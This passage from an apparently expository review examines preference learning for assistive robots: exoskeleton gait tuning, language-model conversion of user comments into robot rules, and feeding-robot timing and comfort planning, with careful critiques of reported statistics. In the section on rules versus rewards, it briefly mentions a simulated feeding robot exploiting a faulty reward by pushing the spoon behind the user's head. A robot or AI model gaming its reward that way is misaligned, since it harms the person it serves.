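If one formula could predict which gaits people like, engineers could put it into the search that builds the library, and wearers would have fewer gaits to try. Tucker and colleagues looked for such a formula in the hidden comparisons from the 2020 trial.

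They simplified the wearer and exoskeleton to a single weight on top of a leg, an inverted pendulum, and worked with two points. One was the centre of mass, and the other was the centre of pressure, where the force from the ground acts on the foot. In a very cautious gait, the centre of mass stays almost directly above the centre of pressure. In a more dynamic gait, it moves well away from it and the next step catches the fall. Two simple costs capture these styles, and the wearer should prefer the gait with the lower cost:

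static cost = (distance between centre of mass and centre of pressure)²

dynamic cost = (distance between the moving foot and the place where it will land)²

They also fitted a weighted sum of four terms, including the dynamic cost, the speeds of the two points, and the distance from the centre of mass to its target. They tested it by fitting the weights to five people's choices and predicting the sixth person's, repeating this for each person. The table gives the percentage of choices each formula predicted correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

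| Person | Four-term formula, fitted to the other five | Dynamic cost | Static cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 100 | 50 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| 3 | 62.5 | 50 | 37.5 |
| 4 | 75 | 75 | 50 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 100 |
| 6 | 87.5 | 37.5 | 75 |
| Average | 69 | 62.5 | 65 |

The paper reports that the four-term formula and the dynamic cost both capture the preferences of five people, with person 5 as the only outlier. The table supports this for the four-term formula, although its 62.5% accuracy for person 3 is barely better than chance. The table does not support the claim for the dynamic cost, which predicted well for only three people. The dynamic cost did no better than chance for person 3 and worse than chance for person 6, while the static cost correctly predicted three-quarters of person 6's choices. Averaged over all six people, the static cost did slightly better than the dynamic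 cost.

The paper also calls the two costs directly opposed, but a gait can evidently score well on both. If the costs always ranked gaits in opposite orders, each person's two percentages would add up to 100, but person 2's add up to 175.

These figures rest on very few choices. They come in steps of 12.5 points, which implies eight comparisons per person, but the protocol had four, and the paper does not explain the difference. Still, the table supports the wider conclusion, that probably no single measure captures every wearer's preferences, better than it supports the claim about five people and an outlier. The formula fitted to the other five would have predicted the wrong gait for person 5 seven times out of eight.

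Tucker's thesis also describes a later experiment to find out which preferences people share. It used an algorithm named ROIAL, which maps a wearer's preferences across the whole range of gaits instead of searching only for the best one. The wearer labels each gait "very bad", "bad", "neutral" or "good", and the algorithm avoids gaits it predicts the wearer would label "very bad". Three nondisabled people each tried 30 of the 1,750 possible combinations of four gait settings, plus ten more to check the predictions. Most predictions were within one label of the person's answer, which is a loose standard when there are only four labels.

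All three people strongly disliked gaits with the least sideways or the least forward tilt of the pelvis, but they disagreed about step length and duration. If this pattern held for more people, engineers could remove gaits with those tilts from the library and ask each wearer only about the settings on which people differ.

### Quicker learning at the hip

Comparisons have since become a common way to tune lighter exoskeletons too. Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (2025), in *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*, cut the procedure to 12 comparisons. Eight healthy people, average age 27, walked on a treadmill wearing a 5 kg hip device. In each comparison they walked for 20 seconds with one pattern of assistance, 5 seconds with none and 20 seconds with another. This made nine minutes of walking in total, not counting the pauses to answer. The patterns varied in six features: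 the strength, peak time and build-up time of the push, for both the backward and the forward swing of the leg.

The learned reward was a weighted sum of the six features. Six weights are few enough to learn from 12 answers, but any nonzero weight gives one end of a feature's range the highest score. If someone likes a build-up lasting 15% of the stride and dislikes 10% and 20% equally, the best available weight is zero, so the length of the build-up has no effect on the reward. CoSpar's Gaussian process could represent a preference for a middle value, though it would probably need more answers.

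As a check, the researchers compared each person's learned pattern with altered versions of it. Most people chose the learned pattern, but the check failed for four of the eight when the build-up time was altered. Ramella and colleagues infer that people care less about the build-up once the strength and timing of the peak suit them. The limits of the weighted sum could also explain this result, and they list the assumption of a linear reward as a limitation of the study.

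The hip exoskeleton study's most useful finding may be that people's choices went along with the ratio of the device's negative power to its positive power. Power is the device's torque multiplied by the speed at which the hip is turning, and it is negative when the device pushes against the leg's movement. For every person, this ratio was lower on average in the patterns they chose than in the ones they rejected. The Atalante team found no such agreement across wearers. The difference may be that a hip exoskeleton assists a leg that has its own rhythm, so wearers may well notice a push at the wrong moment. The study did not optimise the power ratio directly, so for now it is only a proxy that fits the comparisons.

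Tuning by preference can also accompany lower energy use, as Schäfer and colleagues found. In *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tuned six settings of a hip exoskeleton in 20 rounds of paired comparisons. They also used a Gaussian process to estimate preference, and concentrated the candidate settings where the estimate was high. The learned settings agreed with people's later choices 90.7% of the time, and walking took 14.5% to 15.4% less energy than without assistance. This comparison doesn't show how much of the saving came from the tuning.

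A gait that suits one speed may be wrong at another, and repeating the procedure for each speed would tire the wearer. Baek, Park and Kim (2026), in *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, let a model share answers between similar conditions. They tested it on existing answers from nine healthy adults, who had used ankle exoskeletons at different walking speeds or elbow exoskeletons with different loads and levels of fatigue. With only five settings tried per condition, sharing raised the correlation between the estimated preferences and those learned from all the data from 0.64 to 0.72 at the ankle, and from 0.48 to 0.53 at the elbow. Sharing also reduced the number of settings needed to reach those correlations by about 37% at the ankle and 17% at the elbow. In simulations where preferences changed abruptly between conditions, sharing made the estimates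 worse. The researchers have not yet shown that sharing helps when a device learns while someone is wearing it.

### Two wearers with paraplegia

In 2020, Tucker and colleagues wrote that people with paraplegia probably have different preferences from nondisabled people, and that the next step was to run trials with paraplegic participants. Tucker reports such a trial in her thesis. Its two participants both had complete paralysis of the legs from spinal injuries at chest level. One had spent more than 300 hours in Atalante and the other fewer than 30.

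The team used a different gait library, which has European certification for clinical use. It has three settings: step length, steps per minute, and how far the body's weight shifts forward or back. Each person came for two sessions of about two hours, on separate days. In the first, ROIAL took 15 rounds to map the person's preferences, using the same four labels as before. In the second, LineCoSpar searched for the best gait for 15 more rounds with the experienced wearer and 25 with the other. The sessions ended when the operator felt the gait was comfortable enough.

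The two wearers' maps looked similar after the first session, but their best gaits differed after the second. The experienced wearer's best gait had 11 cm steps at 74 steps a minute, or about 0.14 m/s, and the other's had 13 cm steps at 80 a minute, or about 0.17 m/s. (The thesis prints the step lengths as 0.11 and 0.13 cm, but the unit must be metres.) The difference may reflect preference, but the wearers also differed in experience and in the height of their injuries, which affects trunk control.

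The team had time for only one check. They gave each person the learned gait without saying what it was, and both rated it "good", meaning they would be willing to use it for a long time. This is encouraging but much weaker than the check with nondisabled wearers, because neither person compared the gait with a random one or with the gait they normally used. If most gaits in a certified library are "good", a randomly chosen one would probably get the same rating.

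The team also scheduled a five-minute break every 20 minutes to prevent pressure sores, a precaution the nondisabled participants had not needed. People with complete spinal injuries usually cannot feel their skin below the injury, so a wearer could rate a gait "good" while a strap was damaging her leg. Her answers could give the algorithm information about balance, jolts and how the movement felt in her upper body, but protecting her skin depended on the scheduled breaks.

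## People with paralysis: the effort of giving feedback

Answering questions about a robot takes effort, and people with paralysis may have little energy to spare. Someone who cannot lift her hands may need a voice command, a switch or an eye tracker to give each answer, and a method that learns from her choices requires that effort for every choice.

To measure this burden, Shankar and colleagues recruited ten adults, average age 45, whose partial or complete paralysis limited the use of their arms. Eligible diagnoses included spinal cord injury, stroke and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which gradually destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. On a clinical scale of independence, the group averaged 48.1 out of 91 for movement and self-care and 33.9 out of 35 for communication and thinking.

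Participants watched videos of a Stretch 3, a slim wheeled robot with one arm, fetching items for a meal in a wheelchair-accessible kitchen and bringing them to the user. The robot drove itself, while a hidden operator controlled its arm. The researchers wanted to learn how fast each person preferred the robot to move, how often it should announce what it was doing, and how much distance it should keep.

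### Three ways of asking

Every participant used three methods, in an order that varied from person to person.

| Method | What the person did | Average time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Chose levels for the settings in seven situations | 4 min 10 s | Finished |
| Pairwise comparisons | Chose between two versions of the robot's behaviour, up to 153 times | 30 min (the limit) | About 41 answers |
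| Free comments | Watched the task in phases and spoke or typed a reaction | 6 min 16 s | 4 to 226 words, 73 on average |

After each method, participants rated their workload on the NASA-TLX, a standard survey covering mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and perceived performance. Free comments scored better than comparisons on every scale. They also scored better than the questionnaire on mental demand, physical demand and performance, but slightly worse on effort and frustration. Shankar and colleagues attribute the two worse scores to one participant who had just done the comparisons and was still exhausted. Without that participant, comments score better than the questionnaire on both.

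That explanation is plausible, but in a group of ten, dropping one person can reverse a small difference. The paper calls the reduction in workload significant but reports no statistical test. A cautious reading is that commenting was much less tiring than half an hour of comparisons and about as tiring as the questionnaire, which took less time.

The comparison method was also unusually demanding because it covered every possible pair. At 44 seconds per answer, all 153 would have taken nearly two hours. Methods that select which pairs to compare need far fewer answers. Ramella and colleagues used 12 comparisons for a hip exoskeleton, which would take about nine minutes at the same pace. Seven kitchen situations may need more comparisons than one walking condition. Shankar and colleagues argue that even well-chosen comparisons are too demanding for this group, but they did not test whether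 a short series of them would be harder on people than six minutes of commenting.

They object to the questionnaire mainly because a researcher has to write a new one for every task and every new robot ability. With comments, people can describe what bothered them in their own words. But the system can only adjust the settings on its list, so a participant's comment that she would rather get the plate herself would have no effect on the robot.

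### From a comment to a rule

The system turns a comment into settings in five steps:

1. It collects the person's background from an interview, the phases of the task, the available settings with their permitted levels, and the comment.
2. For each phase, a language model (Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash) sorts the facts under the headings of the Occupational Therapy Practice Framework, a clinical standard for describing what helps or hinders someone in daily life. A remark that the robot feels unsafe on the left side, for instance, goes under the person's values and beliefs.
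3. The model writes a default for each setting, any exceptions, and a reason. One example keeps a medium distance by default and a large one when the robot approaches from the side, because the user disliked having it in her personal space.
4. The model converts these statements into decision trees, one per setting. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a permitted level.
5. The system repeats the process ten times, and a second model (OpenAI's GPT-5.1) scores the structure of each set of trees. The highest score wins, and the earliest set wins a tie. If none of the ten is perfect, a person reviews them.

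The clinical sorting is meant to preserve the reason for a remark, which a direct translation can miss. Shankar and colleagues report severe errors when early tests skipped the sorting, but they did not measure how much it helps.

The second model checks only whether each question asks about one observable thing, yes and no have separate branches, and every path ends in a permitted level. It is instructed to ignore the clinical logic, so a well-formed tree that sends the robot quickly towards someone who asked for slowness would get full marks. If several sets get full marks but contain different settings, the system takes whichever came first, which is little better than picking one at random. The paper does not report how often the settings differed across the ten runs.

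### What the checks covered

Two experts separately traced all 42 of the model's statements about the ten participants into the decision trees and found no errors. The researchers also made 360 faulty versions of approved trees, and the second model scored them with 97% accuracy.

Three occupational therapists, with an average of six years' experience, rated the model's reasoning and then the final rules. They judged whether the rules avoided physical risks and matched what the person had said, and their ratings were favourable. All three ratings were within one point of each other on a five-point scale for 93.3% of the reasoning items and 90% of the rule items. These percentages measure how closely the therapists agreed, not how highly they rated the items.

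The therapists also criticised the system because it did not use a diagnosis to adjust settings before the person had said anything. Doing so could give a sensible starting point, such as extra room around a wheelchair. It would also put the diagnosis in place of the user's own input, the kind of substitution that Ghosh and colleagues warn about.

Participants reviewed the rules made from their own comments. Most found the settings appropriate, understood what the robot would do, and said they would use it. But nobody reviewed rules made from another person's comments or from their own questionnaire answers, so the participants' approval may only mean that the rules looked reasonable. The researchers did not compare the behaviours that the three methods would produce, partly because nobody finished the comparison task.

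Participants never saw a robot follow the rules in person. Shankar and colleagues cite research in which people judged simple robot tasks much the same on video as in person, which supports using video for a robot that puts a plate on a counter. They leave tasks involving touch, such as feeding, for later work.

The study also included only people who could speak, type or use a similar method, some with mildly slurred speech. For people who cannot, the ranking of the methods might reverse. Typing a 73-word comment with the eyes would take more than seven minutes at a plausible speed of ten words a minute, while a comparison needs only a single signal to choose an option.

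That signal might come from the brain. *Customizing skills for assistive robotic manipulators* (Batzianoulis, Iwane and colleagues, 2021) used error-related potentials, the brain's electrical responses to a perceived mistake, to personalise a robot arm for people with limited use of their arms. The mini review *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* found 13 studies using these signals with robots, all in laboratories. In one, the computer detected them about 87% of the time. Detection mistakes would matter, since Tien and colleagues' simulated robots behaved much worse when some answers were wrong.

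### What rules gain and lose

Shankar and colleagues' system produces a set of rules rather than a reward function. Because the robot doesn't maximise a score, it can't exploit a faulty one, as the simulated feeding robot did when it pushed the spoon behind the head. A wrong rule does limited, visible harm, such as a robot that keeps stopping too close, and the user or a therapist can read the rule and correct it.

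Rules can also depend on the occasion. In the dinner example, a reward fitted to comparisons from both rushed and sociable meals made the user look indifferent to speed. The rule "slow if a guest is present, otherwise fast" keeps both preferences, provided the robot can detect a guest.

The main drawback of rules is that they don't record how strongly the user holds each preference. If the kitchen is too narrow for the robot to both keep a large distance and put the plate within reach, a reward function would rank the two preferences, rightly or wrongly, but the decision trees don't. The trees also give little guidance on unfamiliar tasks, and they don't show which preferences are uncertain and worth asking about next.

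Separate trees for each setting can also miss combinations of settings. For the user who is startled by a robot that is both fast and silent, the model could put "fast" in one tree and "always announce" in another, which would suit her. But if the robot announced itself less as she grew comfortable, as the therapists suggested, and her speed rule stayed the same, it would sometimes be both fast and silent, and would startle her.

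### Preferences that a robot may overrule

A person can have many preferences about care. *A Taxonomy of Preferences for Physically Assistive Robots* (Canal, Alenyà and Torras, 2017) divides them into decision-making preferences, which affect what the robot does next (such as whether it warns someone before touching their foot), and configuration preferences, which affect how it does it (such as how hard it pushes the shoe). Modifiers limit a preference to a time of day, a place or the presence of certain people. Global preferences apply to every task unless a task-specific one overrides them.

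The scheme's example user is Aunt Mery, a fictional 80-year-old with back pain and a healing fracture in her right arm. She likes a slow breakfast and wants the robot on her left in the kitchen and on her right in the dining room. She can hold her foot up for 30 seconds without help, or for a minute with a relative there. The tables list 28 preferences for feeding, putting on a coat and putting on shoes. Collecting all of these by questionnaire would be tedious, and few people would think of them all in a six-minute comment.

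The taxonomy leaves out safety, on the grounds that a robot touching people must be safe from the start and users should not be able to change that. But it treats physical limits as preferences, so someone who cannot move her right arm counts as preferring not to use it. This simplifies the scheme but mixes needs with tastes, which matters when a robot weighs preferences against each other.

In *Are Preferences Useful for Better Assistance?*, Canal, Torras and Alenyà (2021) built a robot that weighs the user's preferences. Its planning software is rewarded for actions that match them and penalized for others, but it can still choose the others. A robot told not to talk may speak anyway, for example to warn that it will hold the spoon still instead of putting it in the user's mouth. That flexibility is useful for speech, but if the user's arm cannot bend, a fixed limit would be safer than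 a penalty.

Thirty nondisabled adults, aged 20 to 39, tested the robot on feeding with an empty spoon, shoe fitting and jacket dressing. Before each task they chose the robot's speed and how much it should talk. For feeding they also chose its distance, and for the other two tasks they chose how well they could move the foot or arm, pretending to have an injury if they liked. They then went through the task twice. For two of the three tasks, one run followed their choices and the other deliberately did not. For the remaining task, neither run followed them.

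Participants had to say which run had used their preferences, or that they were unsure. They were right 72% of the time, against 33% for random guessing. The paper's figures work out to 47 correct answers out of 60 when one run had used their preferences, and 18 out of 30 when neither had. Some participants later said they had assumed that one of the runs must have used their preferences.

People could therefore usually recognise behaviour that they had only described in advance. The evidence that they enjoyed it more is weaker. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that the interaction was more pleasant when the robot used their preferences. The average was 4.0 out of 5 when one of the two runs had used their preferences and 3.3 when neither had. They did not rate the runs separately, and the statement was worded as if using preferences improves the interaction.

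Canal and colleagues chose nondisabled participants because the technology was immature and they feared that trials in a care home would cause stress and false hopes. Those are fair reasons to keep an untested arm away from frail people, but the researchers could still have asked disabled people about videos, as Shankar and colleagues did.

### Spoken corrections and changes that never happened

People can also comment while the robot is touching them. *VoicePilot* (Padmanabha, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tested a feeding robot's spoken interface, built on a language model, with 11 older adults. *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to scratching, feeding, and wiping an arm with a dry cloth.

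In their system, a language model changes the planned movement itself. "Go slower" halves the speed along the whole path, which Assistive Gym's speed penalty would not do. A request about one body part fades with distance. If the user asks for more force near her wrist, the system multiplies the planned force at each point by

1 + (k − 1) × exp(−d² / (2 × 7²))

where d is the distance from the wrist in centimetres and k is the size of the change, normally 2. The force doubles at the wrist, rises by 61% at 7 cm and by 14% at 14 cm. The robot then confirms the change aloud, or asks a question if the request was unclear, which happened with 17% of remarks.

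Eighteen people aged 74 to 90, from an independent living community, tried three versions of the robot on all three tasks. One version changed its movement and replied, another changed its movement without replying, and the third paused as if listening and then carried on as before. With the two versions that changed their movement, the scratching tool reached the target and people got the deliberately slow spoon to move three to four times as fast. Everyone preferred the robot that replied, although one participant thought the confirmations could become annoying in the long run.

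Participants could tell that the unresponsive robot had failed to move to the itch, but with the washcloth, most agreed that they had achieved their aim. Their ratings did not differ significantly from those for the full system, and some described changes in force that had not occurred. Wang and colleagues link this to the illusion of control, the tendency to credit one's own actions for what happens next.

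A user's satisfaction is thus poor evidence that a robot has changed how hard it presses. If she wrongly believes the pressure has dropped, she will stop asking for less, and her skin will still be under the same force. Any system that learns preferences about force needs sensor readings as well as the user's reports.

### Letting people see the robot learn

The opposite problem also occurs, when a robot learns a lot from someone's answers but she cannot tell. Many methods pick the question whose answer should teach the robot most (the one with the highest information gain). *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) shows that this tends to produce options a person can easily tell apart. It also proposes that the robot ask only while the expected value of an answer exceeds the effort of giving it. That effort should be rated high for someone with paralysis, but a designer would still have to choose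 the number.

The questions that teach a robot the most can look discouraging to the user. Suppose a robot hands over a cup, and the user cares only about gentleness, scored from −1 to 1. Once the robot has nearly learned this, the most informative question compares movements that it currently rates as equal, such as a high handover and a low one, both with gentleness 0. The user sees two mediocre handovers, although the robot could already produce one with gentleness close to 1.

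*Here's What I've Learned* (2021) addresses this by choosing questions that also show the user what the robot has learned. *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2024) proposes an algorithm called CMA-ES-IG. It builds on CMA-ES, a search method that samples candidate movements from a probability distribution, has the user rank them, and shifts the distribution towards those she ranked highest. The candidates improve from round to round but often look alike, so CMA-ES-IG samples many and shows the user a few that differ clearly.

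In simulations with eight features, the options shown over 30 rankings had an average quality of about 0 with information gain, 0.69 with CMA-ES and 0.75 with CMA-ES-IG, where 1 is the best possible. With 32 features, CMA-ES-IG also learned the user's preferences more accurately than information gain did. With four features, it was slightly less accurate, according to *Improving through Interaction*, the later and longer account by Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025).

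Fourteen university students, median age 24, then taught a robot arm to hand them a marker, a cup or a spoon, and taught a small tabletop robot to express emotions. The table combines their scores for both robots. Ease of use and visible learning are scored from 0 to 8, and overall rank from 0 (worst) to 2 (best).

| Method | Ease of use | Visible learning | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 5.13 | 4.48 | 0.63 |
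| CMA-ES | 4.87 | 4.69 | 0.89 |
| CMA-ES-IG | 5.50 | 5.18 | 1.48 |

CMA-ES-IG was not significantly easier to use than information gain, so its main advantage over that method was that people could see progress. The students rated, for example, whether the robot had become more competent because of them. Nobody measured whether the final handovers suited them better. The handover task had four features, and in simulations with that many features, information gain was slightly more accurate.

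Visible progress could still help someone who tires quickly, since she can stop once the options look good enough. By ranking three movements, she also makes three comparisons after watching three 9-second handovers instead of six. But the students ranked them by dragging boxes across a screen, which many people with paralysis could not do. Dennler and colleagues acknowledge that they need to test the method with people who have motor impairments, using eye trackers, voice commands or breath-operated devices.

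### Learning without asking

Asking users no questions would burden them least. In *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026), a robot watches which household tasks a person does herself and which she hands over. A model that interprets images rates each task high, medium or low on 15 demands, including strength, reaching up, bending down and memory. From these ratings, a simple statistical model estimates how likely the user is to want help with a new task.

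The estimate comes into play when a request is vague. If the user says "help me with the laundry", the system lists possible tasks and gives each a score:

overall score = relevance to the situation × likelihood that the user wants help with it

Suppose picking up a dropped sock has a relevance of 0.6 and a likelihood of 0.9, while fetching the detergent has a relevance of 0.9 and a likelihood of 0.3. Multiplying the two gives 0.54 for the sock and 0.27 for the detergent, so the robot would offer to pick up the sock. For someone who bends easily but avoids lifting, the likelihoods would change, and the robot might offer to fetch the detergent instead.

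The researchers staged three versions of this scene, in which the user avoided either reaching up, bending or heavy lifting, and ran each ten times. At least one of the top two suggestions was useful and matched the user's pattern in nine of the reaching runs and all of the bending and lifting runs. Without the likelihood score, seven of the reaching runs and six of the lifting runs had no top-two suggestion involving the demand the user avoided. Generating the suggestions took about a minute, or just over 20 seconds with a faster setting that gave worse results in two of the three versions.

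No intended users have tried the system, and the user in the videos behaved consistently by design. In real life, someone might fold her own laundry because she enjoys it, or because the robot takes too long. The method also needs examples of tasks a person does herself to infer which tasks she prefers to delegate. If someone with severe paralysis delegates every physical task, the robot has almost nothing to compare her requests with.

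## Feeding robots: bites delivered, comfort and the shared meal

For each bite, a feeding robot picks up a piece of food, waits for the right moment and carries the food to the person's mouth. Companies have sold such machines for decades, but only two, Obi and Neater Eater, are still on the market. *FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) attributes the poor uptake to fixed, preprogrammed movements. Research teams have since put cameras on more expensive arms to find the food and the face, and several teams have tried these arms with people who cannot feed themselves.

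### Getting food onto the fork

Researchers usually judge how well a robot picks up food by the share of attempts that end with food on the fork. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) reports this share for six people who need a carer's help to eat. Five were participants and one was a community researcher, a disabled member of the project team. The user touches a piece of food on a live picture from the robot's camera, then chooses from three outlines of it. A program picks one of seven ways to skewer the piece and adjusts its choices as results come in.

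Between 65% and 88% of attempts succeeded, depending on the person. The team treats 80% as enough for practical use, a figure it takes from *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, a 2020 study by Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues. But the people with motor impairments in that study said, on average, that they could accept a failed pick-up around 30% of the time, which implies a success threshold of about 70%.

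The pick-up rate treats every miss alike and ignores what happens next, so a robot with a perfect rate could still do badly on things users care about. Nanavati, Alves-Oliveira and colleagues (2023), in *Design Principles for Robot-Assisted Feeding in Social Contexts*, interviewed ten people with motor impairments who rely on carers to eat. One woman pointed out that food the robot fails to pick up stays on the plate, but food it drops on the way lands on her. Others cared about bite size. Pieces that are too large are a choking hazard, and the project's community researcher remembered a nurse who cut pieces so small that he expected the meal to take far too long. Most interviewees also disliked the idea of a robot choosing the next piece.

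The rate also depends on the menu. In the 2025 work, a carer noticed that the robot picked up her carrots but not her zucchini, which she thought were too soft or too small. The community researcher likes ramen but did not expect the robot to manage it. Giving it up would avoid lowering the robot's score but make his dinners worse.

### Choosing the moment

The simplest robots offer bites at fixed intervals or wait for a signal, such as a button press or an open mouth. The open-mouth signal works poorly at a shared meal, because people also open their mouths to talk. Several teams have therefore tried to learn the timing from how people eat, and they measure success by how often the predicted timing matches a real bite.

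Ondras, Anwar and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Commensality*, filmed 30 groups of three nondisabled people eating together and marked each time someone lifted food from the plate. Their network predicts whether one of the diners is about to eat. It uses six seconds of data on all three people, including gaze, speech and posture, along with the time since that diner's last bite and the number of bites so far. It was right for 82% of the clips, compared with 72% for a rule that always predicts a bite. The rule scored that high because most of the clips came just before a bite.

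Removing the speech data or the gaze data reduced accuracy by at most half a percentage point, while removing the record of past bites reduced it by about four points. This suggests that much of what the network learned was the pace at which people eat, though conversation may still matter because the signals overlap.

A paralysed diner moves very little, so the fork-lifting movements the network had learned to recognise would not apply. For the robot, Ondras and colleagues built a version that uses data on the two companions but only the bite history of the user. This lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They tested it on a robot with ten groups of three, comparing it with feeding at fixed intervals and feeding when the mouth opened, and report that people preferred the learned timing to both. Padmanabha, Yuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *WAFFLE*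 that the learned timing did not differ significantly from the mouth-open method on most of the ratings.

The WAFFLE system uses wearable sensors, so it needs no cameras on the table. A motion sensor on the user's glasses and a microphone against the throat pick up head movements, chewing and speech. A small network uses one second of these signals to predict the number of seconds until the next bite. The arm moves forward while the prediction is at or below a threshold and stops while the prediction is above it, so the arm can stop halfway if the user starts to talk. If the prediction is 7 seconds, the arm stops with a threshold of 6 seconds but keeps moving with a threshold of 8. The user sets the threshold by choosing one of five levels of assertiveness.

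The predictions were off by 2.8 seconds on average, only a modest improvement on the 3.3 seconds from always guessing the average waiting time. In the more important test, fifteen nondisabled adults, average age 22, sat strapped into a wheelchair and took three bites with each method, first alone and then with a researcher for company, or in the reverse order. The table gives the number who found the timing appropriate.

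| Method | Eating alone | Eating in company |
|---|---|---|
| A bite every 45 seconds | 8 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| A bite when the mouth opens | 15 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Learned timing | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |

At a conversational pace, a 45-second timer did as well on this question as the learned method. Participants still gave learned timing 87% of first-place votes when eating alone and 67% in company, and in company they felt more in control with it than with the timer. Some of that preference may come from familiarity, since they had three practice bites with the learned method and one with each of the others. Three bites are also too few to test a meal's rhythm. One participant said the robot was "smothering me with food when I was hoping to talk".

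Padmanabha and colleagues then tested the system in the homes of two people with motor impairments, who could choose how assertive it was. A man with a spinal cord injury chose the least assertive level, and a woman with multiple sclerosis tried three levels and chose the most assertive. A single threshold based on their average preference would have suited neither. Both gave the robot the highest rating for feeling in control when they ate alone.

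That is surprising because, in the 2023 interviews, automatic timing worried people more than any other way of starting a bite. Interviewees had watched a video of a robot that fed the user when she stopped speaking, and they feared losing control or having a fork arrive while they were listening to someone. They most wanted to start each bite with a button. A likely explanation is that WAFFLE users can stop the arm by turning their head or chewing, although two people are too few to confirm this. The arm also stopped when participants opened their mouths as the fork came close, so for the home trials the team made it finish its approach once it was within 5 cm of the mouth.

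Both learned systems base good timing on how nondisabled people eat, much as some prosthetic knees are designed around how nondisabled people walk. One interviewee told Nanavati and colleagues that she needs about four times as long as her companions to get full, so she eats less in company and eats again at home. A robot that learned its timing from people who finish in the usual time could put the same pressure on her to keep up.

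### Bringing the fork to the mouth

Teams usually count a delivery as a success if the robot stops where the person can take the bite. By that measure, the 2025 system succeeded in 94% of deliveries to one person and 100% to the other five. But a fork that swings past the person's eyes counts the same as one that comes up gently from below.

Belkhale, Gordon and colleagues (2021), in *Balancing Efficiency and Comfort in Robot-Assisted Bite Transfer*, tried to write the difference down. Their planner searches for a path that brings a piece of food of any shape, held at any angle, into a mouth modelled as a tube. It scores each path with two costs. The efficiency cost depends only on where the food ends up:

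efficiency cost = (volume left outside the mouth / original volume)^(1/3)

The cube root makes the formula reward getting the whole piece in, which someone who chokes easily would not want. If half a carrot is left, the cost is 0.79, only a little below the 1.0 for no bite at all. If a tenth is left, the cost is 0.46, and finishing that last tenth lowers it to 0.

The comfort cost treats the space around the face as personal. The planner draws a line straight out from the mouth and looks at every visible part of the food, fork and robot arm. For a part at distance z from the face along that line, and offset x from it,

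comfort cost = 1 − exp(−α × xᵀΣx / z²)

where α sets how quickly the cost rises, and Σ makes an offset above the line count for more than the same offset below it. The planner averages this over all the parts. With α and the directional weights set to 1 for illustration, a part of the arm 10 cm off the line costs 0.63 when it is 10 cm from the face and 0.11 when it is 30 cm away. The cheap region is a cone that is narrow at the lips and widens with distance, tilted downwards out of the person's view.

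The full cost of a path adds up its steps, charging more for uncomfortable ones, and then adds a charge for the final position:

path cost = sum of [step length × (1 + γ × comfort cost)] + β₁ × final comfort cost + β₂ × final efficiency cost

The weights γ, β₁ and β₂ set the trade-off between comfort and the amount of food delivered. The team tried different weights in more than 500 simulated bites and measured the comfort and food costs.

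| What the planner weighted | Comfort cost | Efficiency cost |
|---|---|---|
| Both, at the chosen weights | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Mostly comfort | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Mostly efficiency | 0.97 | 0.43 |
| Neither, only the length of the path | 0.79 | 0.91 |

Optimizing further for comfort lowered that cost by only 0.03 and nearly doubled the other, so the team chose weights at the bend in the trade-off curve. This is a sensible way to avoid a poor choice, but a given user might prefer a different point.

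Six nondisabled people, aged 19 to 55, ate carrots from a fork held by a real robot arm. The pandemic had ruled out inviting disabled participants. The carrots sat on the fork at four different angles, and participants tried four planners. One used both a comfort cost and an efficiency cost, two used only one of these costs, and the fourth always brought the food to the same final position. Participants ranked the planner with both costs significantly above each of the others, but their ratings of individual bites were less clear. For ease of biting, the combined planner was significantly better than the comfort-only planner but not the efficiency-only one. For comfort, it was significantly better only than the fixed-position planner. The comfort-only planner was not rated significantly more comfortable than the efficiency-only one, so the study gives only weak evidence that the comfort cost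 measures how comfortable people feel.

Participants' remarks fit the formula better than their ratings do. They said the robot should have come from underneath, and they tended to lean back when it approached from above and lean in when it came from below. Belkhale and colleagues considered more objective measures of comfort but rejected them. They rejected time and path length because these mostly reflect how far the arm has to travel, and force because the bite itself often exerts more than the small pushes that might make a delivery unpleasant.

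The comfort cost has no term for speed or force. The robot moves at a steady speed, and a separate controller makes the fork give way when the mouth pushes on it with more than about 0.25 N. Assistive Gym's penalty for high force near the target starts only at 10 N.

Leaning toward or away from the fork requires neck movement. Two of the ten people in the 2020 study had little or none, so the robot had to place the food inside their mouths. Researchers at Cornell University designed a robot for this. According to Advanced Science News' *Using machine learning robotic feeding system empowers users with mobility issues*, some users can open their mouths less than an inch, and a muscle spasm can occur while the fork is inside. The robot therefore tracks the mouth continuously instead of looking once and assuming that the person will stay still. The team also wanted users to be able to point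 with the tongue to the part of the mouth that can bite. For these users, comfort means that the fork yields to sudden movements and puts the food where they can chew it. It has little to do with personal space, since the fork has to enter it. Belkhale and colleagues' planner models the mouth as a tube that is the same all the way round, so it cannot represent where a person can chew.

### How much the robot should decide

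At each of these steps, either the robot or the user can make the decision. Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied which option ten people with motor impairments preferred. The participants were aged 28 to 57, most of them paralysed by spinal cord injuries. A robot arm on a tripod beside each person's own wheelchair fed them pieces of apple, strawberry and cantaloupe.

In the least automatic version, the user decided how the fork should skewer the fruit (straight down or tilted), when the robot should approach, and how it should present the food (level or tilted). In each of three other versions, the robot made one of these decisions. Participants tried each of these three versions twice, once without a fault and once with a deliberate error that the robot corrected after one try. The timing error, for instance, was a five-second delay after the robot detected the open mouth.

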